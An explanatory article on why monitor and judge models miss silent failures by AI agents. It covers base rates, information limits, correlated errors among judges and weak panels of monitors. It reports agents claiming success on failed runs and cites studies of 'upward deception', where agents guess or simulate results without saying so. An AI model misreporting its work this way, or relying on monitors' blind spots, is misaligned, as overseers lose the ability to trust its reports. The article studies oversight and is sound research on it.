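# Can a monitor model catch failures that every AI agent reports as success?

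## What a silent failure is and how a monitor is scored

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as databases, files or a web browser. Organisations can link several agents so that one fetches data, another processes it and another writes up the result. Agents sometimes report a task as finished when the result is wrong. If no program crashed and no warning appeared, people have no particular reason to check. A common safeguard is a monitor, which is a second model or an ordinary program that examines the agents' work and decides whether to raise an alarm. Researchers usually call a monitor a judge when it is a language model that gives a verdict on a finished run.

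Suppose a company's database holds 1,000 sales records for the quarter. One agent requests all 1,000 but receives 500, because the database interface returns at most 500 at a time. The reply carries the usual success code and no error. A second agent adds up the 500 amounts correctly, and a third writes a clear report based on the total. All three report success, but the company's sales figure is about half what it should be.

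Some real interfaces behave like this. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, probed public research APIs (the channels through which one program requests data from another). When they asked for more records per page than the interface allows, 6 of the 14 APIs they could test returned fewer records with a success status and no error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately caused nearly the same failure by cutting a data read short. The agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported a "total revenue across all rows" of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

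### Silent failures, honest failures and lies

A silent failure is a run that ends with a wrong or missing result and gives no error signal. It is also a false success if the agent says the task is complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card, although the database has no record of it. An honest failure is a failed run in which the agent says it could not finish, so people know the work still has to be done.

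A crash is easier to deal with than any of these because it stops the run and leaves an error code that ordinary software can catch. An explicit refusal also changes what agents do next. Kaynar and colleagues held the tool and the point of failure fixed and varied only what the tool returned. Agents asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in 35% of runs when they received misleading partial data, and in 16% when they received a plain statement that the data was unavailable.

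Researchers define silent failure differently. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) count a run as a silent failure whenever the agent misses its goal without an error or crash. This includes many runs where the agent gives up and transfers the customer to a human, which are honest failures under the definition above. Advani sorts failed customer-service runs by the wording of the agent's last message, and about a fifth of them fit neither "false success" nor "honest failure". In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) writes as the operator of a running assistant and defines silent failure more broadly, as a failure whose error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on, so an unread error in a log counts. Wu links this to "gray failure", a term from cloud computing for a component that degrades while failure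 detectors report it as healthy.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to accept as true. If the speaker believes a false statement, it is inaccurate but not a lie. The benchmark tries to separate the two by asking a model about the same fact twice, once under pressure to misstate it and once neutrally. Some papers are less strict and say that an agent with a false success has lied. By the MASK definition, no agent in the sales example lies, because none of them has noticed that half the records are missing.

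The distinction between a false report and a lie is hard to apply outside experiments built for the purpose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) use "lie" mainly for a claim of success on a run that failed when they graded it again, but they add that their check shows only that the report was false, not whether the agent knew. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) applies the label "agentic upward deception" to agents that guess, simulate a result or switch to another source of information without mentioning it. So a published "deception rate" may consist largely of what others would call false successes. Scoring a monitor depends on whether the report was false.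 Intent matters more for how much a monitor can trust the rest of the record, since an agent that meant to conceal a failure would presumably be careful in its earlier messages too.

### What the monitor gets to see

At minimum, a monitor receives the agent's final report. In the sales example, that is a tidy document with a plausible total. A monitor that sees only the report has little to go on except the agent's own claim of success, and the reliability of that claim varies widely between agents. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents that operate a computer on the same 361 tasks. When the stronger agent said it had finished, it was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the weaker agent. The stronger agent never declared failure, while the weaker one did so 142 times.

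With the whole transcript, the monitor also has the agents' intermediate messages, their tool calls and what the tools returned. It can read that the first agent asked for 1,000 records and got 500. This is a reason to suspect a failure but doesn't prove one, because the transcript would be the same if the database held only 500 sales.

Independent evidence is evidence that the agents did not write, such as the final state of a database, a screenshot or a test result. Here a single query that counts the quarter's records would return 1,000 and expose the failure. When people say that a monitor "reads the agents' outputs", they mean the final report or the transcript, not independent evidence.

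*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to generate checking programs for agent tasks. When the environment's state and the transcript are both relevant to a requirement, the programs should rely on the state, since an agent can write that a booking is cancelled without cancelling it. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two existing judges certified the run as a success, but a verifier that could read the machine's own media store later refuted this.

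The kinds of access a monitor can have don't form a simple ranking, though, because the final state shows where a run ended up but can reveal little about how it got there. In a test on personal-assistant tasks, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) separates 411 criteria about the agent's conduct, such as whether it consulted the required sources or did things in the right order, from 2,175 about the outcome. It notes that many of the actions behind the conduct criteria leave no record in the final state. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) examine the same issue for a simulated shop in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*. An evaluator can apply a fixed rule to the final cart to establish whether the customer got exactly the right items, which someone with only the transcript has to infer. But the cart doesn't show whether the agent's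 searches found what the customer had asked for by the time of each search. Judging that requires the full record of the simulation, including when the customer first mentioned each item.

Practical monitors mix these levels. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three monitors. WebVoyager's judge receives screenshots and the agent's final answer but no history of its actions. WebJudge receives selected screenshots and the full action history, but its designers left out the final answer because the agent might have made it up. The paper's own verifier receives screenshots, the action history and the final answer. A result for "an LLM judge" therefore means little unless one knows which inputs the judge received.

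The levels of access also help to separate three causes of a missed failure, which call for different remedies:

- The evidence is absent from what the monitor reads. Given only the final sales report, even a perfect reader could not know about the other 500 records.
- The evidence is present and the monitor doesn't use it. Suppose the database's reply had included a line giving the total number of matching records as 1,000, and the monitor passed over it.
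- The monitor shares the agents' mistake. It sees 500 rows and assumes, as the first agent did, that a successful reply is a complete one. A shared error is a mistake that two models make on the same case more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

Scoring a monitor requires ground truth, meaning the correct verdict on each run, determined by a method that does not depend on the monitor. Sediqin and colleagues compare an agent's claim with a fresh grading of its saved output, because when an agent claims success but its recorded score is zero, either the claim or the score could be wrong.

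A miss is a failed run that the monitor passes, and a false alarm is a correct run that it flags. Recall is the share of failed runs that the monitor flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of correct runs that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged runs that failed. The base rate is the share of all runs that fail silently.

Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses, which can reverse the meaning of a result. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) follows statistical testing, where a false alarm is a type I error (a false positive) and a missed detection is a type II error. Papers on verifying agents often treat success as the positive outcome, so a "false positive" is a failed run that the verifier credits as a success, which is a missed detection. Rosset and colleagues report that their verifier had a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 32% on 140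 runs, measured against human verdicts on the outcome. This means it missed 1% of the failed runs and raised a false alarm on 32% of the correct ones. A reader using the statistical testing convention would think it missed 32% of the failed runs and raised a false alarm on 1% of the correct ones.

The base rate causes more trouble than the vocabulary. Suppose agents complete 10,000 runs, of which 200 are silent failures, and a monitor has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. It catches 160 failures and misses 40. It also flags 10% of the 9,800 correct runs, which makes 980 false alarms. Of its 1,140 alarms, 160 are real, so its precision is 14%. Now give the same monitor a worse set of agents, with a base rate of 20%:

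| | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failures in 10,000 runs | 200 | 2,000 |
| Caught | 160 | 1,600 |
| Missed | 40 | 400 |
| False alarms | 980 | 800 |
| Precision | 14% | 67% |
| Failures among the runs it passes | 0.45% | 5.3% |

Nothing about the monitor has changed. At the higher base rate two alarms in three are real, but a pass is worth much less, since about one passed run in nineteen is wrong. The general formula, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026) presents under the heading "base-rate fallacy", is

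$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{recall} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cites the example of breast-cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer and the mammogram has the same 80% recall and 10% false-alarm rate, only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer.

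Test sets tend to hide this effect because researchers fill them with failures. In one set of runs that Naagarajan and Streif use, 87% had failed, and their combined detector, with 63% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, reached 98% precision. They calculate that the same detector's precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. A stricter threshold, with a 5% false-alarm rate, raises precision only to 38% and 10%, respectively, and lowers recall to 58%. An operator also can't look up the base rate of silent failures, because by definition nobody has been told about them, and has to estimate it by checking a random sample of runs with some other method.

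Plain accuracy is also misleading. When 2% of runs are failures, the monitor gives the right verdict on 89.8% of runs, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on 98%.

Many studies instead report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Computing it requires a suspicion score for each run, not just a verdict. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means that every failed run scores higher than every correct one. Like recall and the false-alarm rate, AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing monitors across test sets with different shares of failures. However, it averages over every possible alarm threshold, including ones that no team could use in practice because they would flag half of all runs.

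### Reliable for what?

How useful the monitor in the example is depends on what happens to the runs it flags and the runs it passes. If people review the flagged runs, it is quite useful. They find 160 failures in 1,140 runs, a precision of 14%, while the same number of runs picked at random would contain about 23. The monitor therefore reduces the effort of finding each failure about sevenfold. If the system instead blocks every flagged run automatically, it holds up 980 correct runs to stop 160 bad ones. If it releases every run the monitor passes without review, the 40 missed failures go through, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong result does.

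Published detectors are mostly suited to triage, which is less demanding than autonomous monitoring. Advani's best-known result comes from a simple classifier based on word patterns. When it flags the most suspicious 10% of runs, it catches 72% of false successes at 50% precision, so Advani describes it as a triage signal, not an autonomous monitor. That precision also depends on how common false successes are. The dataset contains 616 false successes and 8,146 correct runs, a base rate of about 7%. At a base rate of 2%, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would fall to roughly 20%. Naagarajan and Streif would likewise use their detector to rank runs for human review.

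Unattended approval is also risky because a monitor's average recall can hide kinds of failure that it always misses. A monitor with 80% recall may not have an 80% chance of catching any given failure. If it cannot detect truncated replies, its recall on them is zero, and it will approve the halved sales figure every quarter.

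## What theory says a reader of outputs can and cannot detect

A monitor may miss every truncated reply because it reads badly or because the text it reads contains no trace of the truncation. A better model can help only in the first case, since there is a statistical limit to what any reader can detect from a given text.

### The information limit

Suppose a monitor reads sales reports from thousands of companies of very different sizes and isn't told how large each one is. If a failed run uses only half of a company's records, its report looks like a correct report from a smaller company. Correct and failed runs then produce nearly the same mix of texts, so any alarm rule flags nearly the same share of both. A rule that flags 10% of the correct runs catches about 10% of the failures, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

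Usually the two mixes differ somewhat, and total variation distance measures by how much. It is the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between how often failed runs produce a text in the set and how often correct runs do. The distance is 0 if the two kinds of run produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. In *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on detecting AI-written prose, Schnell (2026) describes it as one minus the overlap between the two distributions.

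The limit on monitors follows from this definition. An alarm rule picks out a set of texts to flag. Recall and the false-alarm rate are the shares of failed and correct runs whose text falls in that set. The difference between them is one of the gaps just described, so it can't exceed the largest one:

$$\text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le \text{total variation distance}$$

The same limit applies to a rule that sometimes decides at random, because such a rule is a mixture of fixed rules. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) apply this standard result to monitors of AI agents in *Blind to What They Can Fix*. They note that the result covers everything the monitor receives, including any records of earlier runs.

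Now suppose the monitor works for a single company with fairly steady sales. Of the correct reports, 90% show a total in the usual range and 10% show a low one, because some quarters are weak. Of the truncated reports, 70% show a low total and 30% show one in the usual range, because half of a very strong quarter can be as large as a normal one. If these are the only differences, the distance is 0.6. Flagging every low total gives 70% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate, which reaches the limit. The monitor with 80% recall and the same false-alarm rate would need a distance of at least 0.7, so nobody could build it from these reports.

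The limit is only an upper bound, and the real trade-off can be worse. To reach 90% recall in this example, the monitor must also flag two-thirds of the ordinary-looking reports, which raises its false-alarm rate to 70%. The minimum rate under the formula is 30%. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives a similar upper bound on AUROC for text detectors. For distance d, the bound is ½ + d − d²/2, which is 0.92 in this example, but the best AUROC achievable on these reports is 0.80.

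The limit changes if the monitor reads the transcript, which shows that the database returned exactly 500 rows. Every truncated run returns exactly 500 rows, while perhaps one correct quarter in 200 contains exactly 500 sales, so the distance is 0.995. A monitor that flags every 500-row reply catches all the truncations, and at a 2% base rate four of its five alarms are real. A better reader can help here because the monitor has to notice the row count.

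Reading more reports can also help a monitor detect a persistent fault, such as an interface that truncates every reply, though it doesn't help with a refund that went missing once. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that a small difference between two sources becomes detectable with enough independent samples from one of them. According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), the number required grows as 1/d², where d is the distance between the sources, so a distance of 0.1 takes roughly 100 samples.

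Cao and colleagues tested how much a monitor's ability to detect failures depends on what it examines. They had AI agents write programs for games and other tasks, along with checks to run beside the programs. They then changed the environment so that many programs failed even though every action they took was still valid. In Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, the checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 52% of the failures. One check tested whether the number of divers on board rose by one when the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so rescues fell to zero but the check never returned a result. Adding 32 randomly chosen statistics from the execution records to the checks, without changing the programs, reduced misses to 4%, so the records already contained the evidence needed to detect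 most of the failures.

Noticing a change is easier than noticing a failure, though. A general monitor that Cao and colleagues built from records of normal runs missed only 5% of the Seaquest failures, but it raised an alarm in 69% of cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked. The language model GLM-5.2 did worse on a simulated web service. It read daily summaries, and in 57% of the failing deployments of Codex's programs it reported a change before one had happened.

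### When every agent is right and the team is wrong

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, starts from the fact that an agent sees only an observation of the world, and that different worlds can produce the same observation. The paper's central theorem is that the agent can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every observation, all the worlds that could have produced it share at least one valid action. The agent must act the same way in worlds it can't tell apart, so its action has to be valid in all of them. If such an action exists for every observation, the agent can choose it.

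In the sales example, the transcript is the same whether the database holds 500 records or 1,000. The right verdict is "pass" in one case and "flag" in the other, so no fixed verdict is right in both. A monitor that chooses at random is right at most half the time in whichever case it handles worse. If k indistinguishable cases each need a different action, the limit is 1/k. The limit no longer applies if the monitor has another option that is valid in every case, such as counting the records before it decides.

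This theorem is about guarantees, while the information limit is about rates, and confusing the two can lead readers to overstate the theorem. A monitor that flags every 500-row reply can't establish that any particular flag is correct, but nearly all of its flags will be correct if quarters with exactly 500 sales are rare. Two situations that produce the same output make a monitor useless only when both are reasonably common.

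The theorem implies that agents who only talk to each other cannot learn anything that was not already in their combined observations. So unless someone checks the database again, a second monitor, a debate between monitors or an explanation from the first agent cannot establish whether records are missing.

Heng also describes failures in which nothing is hidden. Suppose two agents share a limit of 10 tool calls and each checks only its own count. If each makes 6 calls, both checks pass, but the total is 12. In another example, three agents, A, B and C, each hold a yes-or-no setting. One review requires A and B to match, another requires B and C to match, and a third requires A and C to differ. Any two of these requirements can hold together, but all three can't. A monitor that reviews one handoff at a time may pass every one of them. Heng uses a result from database theory to say that pairwise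 checks are enough only when the pattern of who shares information with whom forms a tree, such as a chain or a hub with spokes. A monitor that reads all the pieces together can detect these contradictions, unlike a missing record.

In the most direct of the ten studies that accompany the theory, a language model read a log of 60 revisions by three teams and had to name the current version. When the last event was visible, the model solved 40 of 40 tasks. When Heng hid it, leaving three equally likely answers, the model solved 12 to 17 across different levels of reasoning effort. Adding a verifier gave 13 of 40, and a majority vote over five attempts gave 13 of 39. Adding one sentence that stated the current version brought the score back to 40.

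The scores near chance follow from how Heng built the tasks, so they are weak evidence for anything beyond the theorem. The models' behavior without the fact is more informative. The main model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45, so it partly reflected that the model was guessing. In a repeat with other models, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 76 of 80 tasks as if the hidden event had changed nothing. A monitor that did the same would treat a successful reply as complete.

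Another study tested something close to a silent failure in deployment. On a telecom customer-service benchmark, Heng let an agent make a change, then undid it without notifying the agent. The agents treated the job as done, so those with no safeguard scored 0.00 on these tasks, and those whose actions had to pass a policy check at the time of the call scored 0.07. When a program kept checking whether the change was still in place and sent one notice if it wasn't, the agents redid the work in all 15 episodes.

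The shared-budget case also occurred in practice. Teams with a shared limit of 20 commands exceeded it in all five runs. When shown the live count, they still exceeded it in four runs out of five. Refusing the 21st command prevented every violation. In another study, separate agents each matched the vocabulary of two databases, and Heng merged their results. Of 40 merged results, 9 contained contradictions that no pairwise check could detect, and a check on the whole network found all nine. A single agent that saw everything produced no such contradictions.

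The agent studies are small, with five runs per condition in the budget study, and most use one model. Heng injected the telecom failures, so the scores measure what happens after such a failure, not how often one occurs. Public data provide some evidence on frequency, since 23 of 45 networks of matched vocabularies contained a contradiction that pairwise checks could not detect. Four of the other studies use no language model and confirm that the proposed mechanisms behave as proved.

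### Why shared mistakes matter

Even when a monitor can see the evidence, it may misread it in the same way the agents did. Suppose the agents err on 500 tasks. A monitor that misses 10% of errors, regardless of which ones they are, lets 50 through, while one that misses 60% of the errors that fooled the agents lets 300 through. The relevant figure is therefore the monitor's miss rate on tasks the agents got wrong. A team that tests its monitor on planted errors could measure a 10% miss rate and still face 60% in use, because the agents' own errors are cases that have already misled one model.

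Two models can be wrong on the same tasks without any contact between them. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks are hard, and the agent and the monitor are each wrong on 41% of the hard tasks and 1% of the rest. Each is then wrong on 500 tasks, or 5%. If their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on about 168 hard tasks and one easy one. The monitor therefore misses about 34% of the agent's errors, not the 5% you would expect from its overall error rate.

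Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they hoped to make critical programs reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, which they were told not to discuss. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and the researchers then ran all of them on a million more. Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But joint failures were substantially more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently, and on some inputs eight versions failed together.

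Knight and Leveson also criticised a proposal to reduce testing by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output was correct whenever they agreed, which resembles the use of a monitor. Two earlier experiments had worked this way, so they could not have detected an error that both versions shared. Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the 1986 findings, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for systems that must almost never fail.

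*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. So a second opinion can be worth having even if its errors are far from independent, but assuming independence would overstate its value.

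### How much a panel of monitors adds

The usual argument for a panel is the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785. If each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and the voters err independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the panel grows. With nine such voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time.

Correlation weakens this quickly. If n votes have average correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + (n−1)r)/n times that of a single vote. For m independent votes it would be 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

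$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Nine voters at r = 0.4 count as about 2.1 independent voters. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so voters at that correlation never count as more than 2.5, however many there are. At r = 0.1, nine voters count as five, and the limit is ten. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula to panels of language models and measures an average correlation of 0.39 on one dataset.

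The formula describes how far averaging reduces noise, assuming that all pairs of monitors are about equally correlated. It doesn't give the panel's recall on a particular kind of failure. If each of nine monitors has only a 40% chance of detecting truncated data, a majority vote catches it 27% of the time even if the monitors are independent, so the panel does worse than a single monitor. Raising an alarm whenever any monitor does would avoid this, but nine independent monitors with 10% false-alarm rates would then flag 61% of correct runs.

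### Two partial guarantees

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) converts a monitor's scores into alarms with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The monitor scores a run after every step. Using runs with known outcomes, the method estimates how many times more likely a sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one, and it raises an alarm if that ratio ever crosses a threshold. It sets the threshold above the highest ratio reached by nearly every known successful run. The operator chooses the maximum false-alarm rate and the acceptable risk of exceeding it. If both are 5%, the method needs at least 59 successful runs. With fewer, it sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm.

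The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it while missing every failure. Sadhuka and colleagues acknowledge this and measure recall separately. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. The method caught 78% of failed runs, with an actual false-alarm rate of 31%.

The same technique can limit misses if the operator swaps the roles of success and failure. The operator then needs a collection of known failures, which is hard to build when nobody has noticed the failures. The information limit still applies. If the scores of correct and failed runs are 0.6 apart, a monitor that misses only 5% of failures must flag at least 35% of correct runs. The labels also have to come from ground truth. If the operator labels runs by what the agents reported, halved sales totals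 enter the set of successes and the method learns to let them through.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a way to detect faulty judges without labels. If two judges give opposite verdicts on the same run, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose two judges grade 100 runs as pass or fail and disagree on 30. They have made at least 30 errors between them, so at least one judge has made 15 or more. If the operator requires every judge to be at least 90% accurate, the disagreements prove that at least one judge falls short, but they don't show which one.

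For tests with more than two possible verdicts, the method searches for a set of correct answers under which all the judges would meet the requirement, and raises an alarm if there is none. Corrada-Emmanuel illustrates this with 25 comparisons of chatbot answers, but wrongly concludes that two graders can't both be right more than half the time on each of three verdicts. The published counts allow it. For example, if the first answer was really better in 7 cases, the second was better in 13 and the other 5 were ties, one grader could be right on 5, 10 and 5 of these, respectively, and the other on 4, 13 and 3. This error doesn't affect the method's general logic.

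The method can't detect errors when all the judges agree. Two judges who agree on all 100 runs may have made no errors or 100 each. Corrada-Emmanuel says that logical consistency can't show whether agreeing judges are correct or have all accepted the same mistaken answer. Disagreement also becomes less frequent as judges share more of their errors, so it gives less warning. Two judges who are each wrong on 10% of runs disagree on 18% of them if their errors are independent, on 8% if they share 60% of their errors, and never if they share all of them.

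### When checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer often takes less work than finding it, which is one reason for optimism about monitors. A completed sudoku takes a minute to verify, however long it took to solve. Heng gives a formal example using a network of items labelled "same" or "opposite". The time needed to detect a contradiction grows only in proportion to the size of the network, while finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, meaning that no fast method is known. A monitor only has to flag a failure, so it could be useful even if it is weaker than the agents.

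The argument works when the answer contains what the checker needs, as a sudoku grid does. A sales report doesn't, so the monitor can add up the 500 amounts, find the total correct and pass the report even though it has a fault outside the arithmetic. Omissions are especially hard to check from the output, because a list of records can show that each record on it exists but not that the list is complete.

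So the checker needs a statement of what a correct result is ("the total of all the quarter's sales", not "the total of the rows supplied") and access to information that shows whether the result meets it. One reliable yes-or-no answer is enough to distinguish two situations that look the same to the checker, and a record count provides it. But a tool helps only if its output differs between the two situations. In Heng's revision-log study, a tool that could read the hidden event raised the score to 40 of 40, while one that returned only notes the model could already see left it at 13. Similarly, the safeguard in an early version of the budget study made no difference because it counted entries in an internal ledger while the teams overspent on shell commands.

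There is also evidence that noticing a failure can be harder than repairing it. Cao and colleagues called Codex back to programs whose checks had missed a failure, without telling it what had changed. It repaired 69 of 77 such failures in Seaquest and all 55 in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps from which the program compiled a daily report. The comparison is imperfect because the repair sessions could experiment in the changed environment, while the original checks covered only what their author had thought of beforehand. When Codex was told in advance that only its checks would call it back, misses in new programs fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. The AppWorld programs had no direct way to check whether their reports were correct, so the new checks compared answers from independent requests, much as a count query would in the sales example. Three open models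 given the same explanation still missed between 84% and 100% of the AppWorld failures.

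## Measurements of how often models make the same mistakes

The earlier example with 1,000 hard tasks, in which a monitor missed 34% of the agent's errors instead of 5%, used invented numbers. Real measurements come mostly from multiple-choice exams, because hundreds of models have answered the same questions and an answer key exists. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It used two public leaderboards, one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most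 questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they aren't the share of errors a monitor would miss. A monitor might work out its own answer and raise an alarm whenever the agent's answer differs. If the monitor is wrong on half of the questions the agent got wrong, and gives the agent's wrong answer on 60% of that half, it misses 30% of the agent's errors.

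The chance rate also assumes that models are equally likely to choose each wrong option, which they aren't. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair with a baseline from the other models' answers to the same question. An operator loses the run whether a shared mistake is specific to the pair or common to nearly every model, but in the second case replacing the monitor with another model won't help much.

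Kim and colleagues also estimated what makes two models' errors more alike. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a base architecture raised agreement by 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimated that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors about 14 points more often than two average models on Helm, and 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

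In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs. The models' deviations from human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for two average models from different companies. Some of this correlation comes from the human ratings themselves, because an unusual human rating shifts both models' apparent errors in the same direction.

A newer test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), supports the exam result. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model chose the right answer for 98.4% of them.

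### Judges and the models they resemble

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement says little about shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score that compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

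$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% and they would choose the same wrong answer on another 0.3%, so they would agree on 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity score is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A score of 0 means they agree only as often as independent models would. Different wrong answers count as disagreement. The full version of the score uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a 51–49 split and a 49–51 split count as nearly the same answer.

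Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark free-text answers to 8,707 hard exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between mark and similarity averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation is justified, because accurate models should get higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

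Goel and colleagues compare judges that favor similar models to interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. Shared errors alone would be enough to produce this preference, because a judge that makes the same mistake as a model will mark the model's wrong answer correct. Kim and colleagues observed this directly when they used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it gave credit for errors it shared. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. In a monitor, the first kind of error would cause missed failures and the second would cause false alarms.

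Both papers conclude that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compares the verdicts of 15 automatic evaluators with expert labels on web tasks. All 15 tended to accept a larger share of failed runs when the agent was stronger. The judges and the stronger agents may share more errors, which would fit the two papers' conclusion, or a strong agent's failed run may look more like a success. Task difficulty doesn't explain the pattern, because the language-model judges accepted a smaller share of failed runs on harder tasks. They accepted 12% on tasks that no other agent had solved and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved.

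### Nine judges on disputed sentences

The correlation of 0.39 in the discussion of effective votes comes from Kohli's panel of nine judge models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On a third, AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. For each item in these three datasets, Kohli used the majority answer from 100 people as ground truth. On a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two chatbot replies.

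To measure how much harm the correlation does, Kohli simulated judges that had the same error patterns but erred independently of each other, after allowing for how much people disagreed about each item.

| | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
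| RewardBench | 2.0 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On the three language-inference datasets, the panel of nine judges scored 8 to 22 points lower than it would have if the judges' errors had been independent. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. With independent errors, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

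Weighting the judges' votes barely helped. When Kohli used the correct answers to give more accurate judges more weight, the panel gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three tests. A standard method that infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes closed about 11% of the gap on AlphaNLI but did worse than a plain vote on MNLI. Another method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI. On 51 of the MNLI items, all nine judges were wrong, so no weighting could have produced the correct answer.

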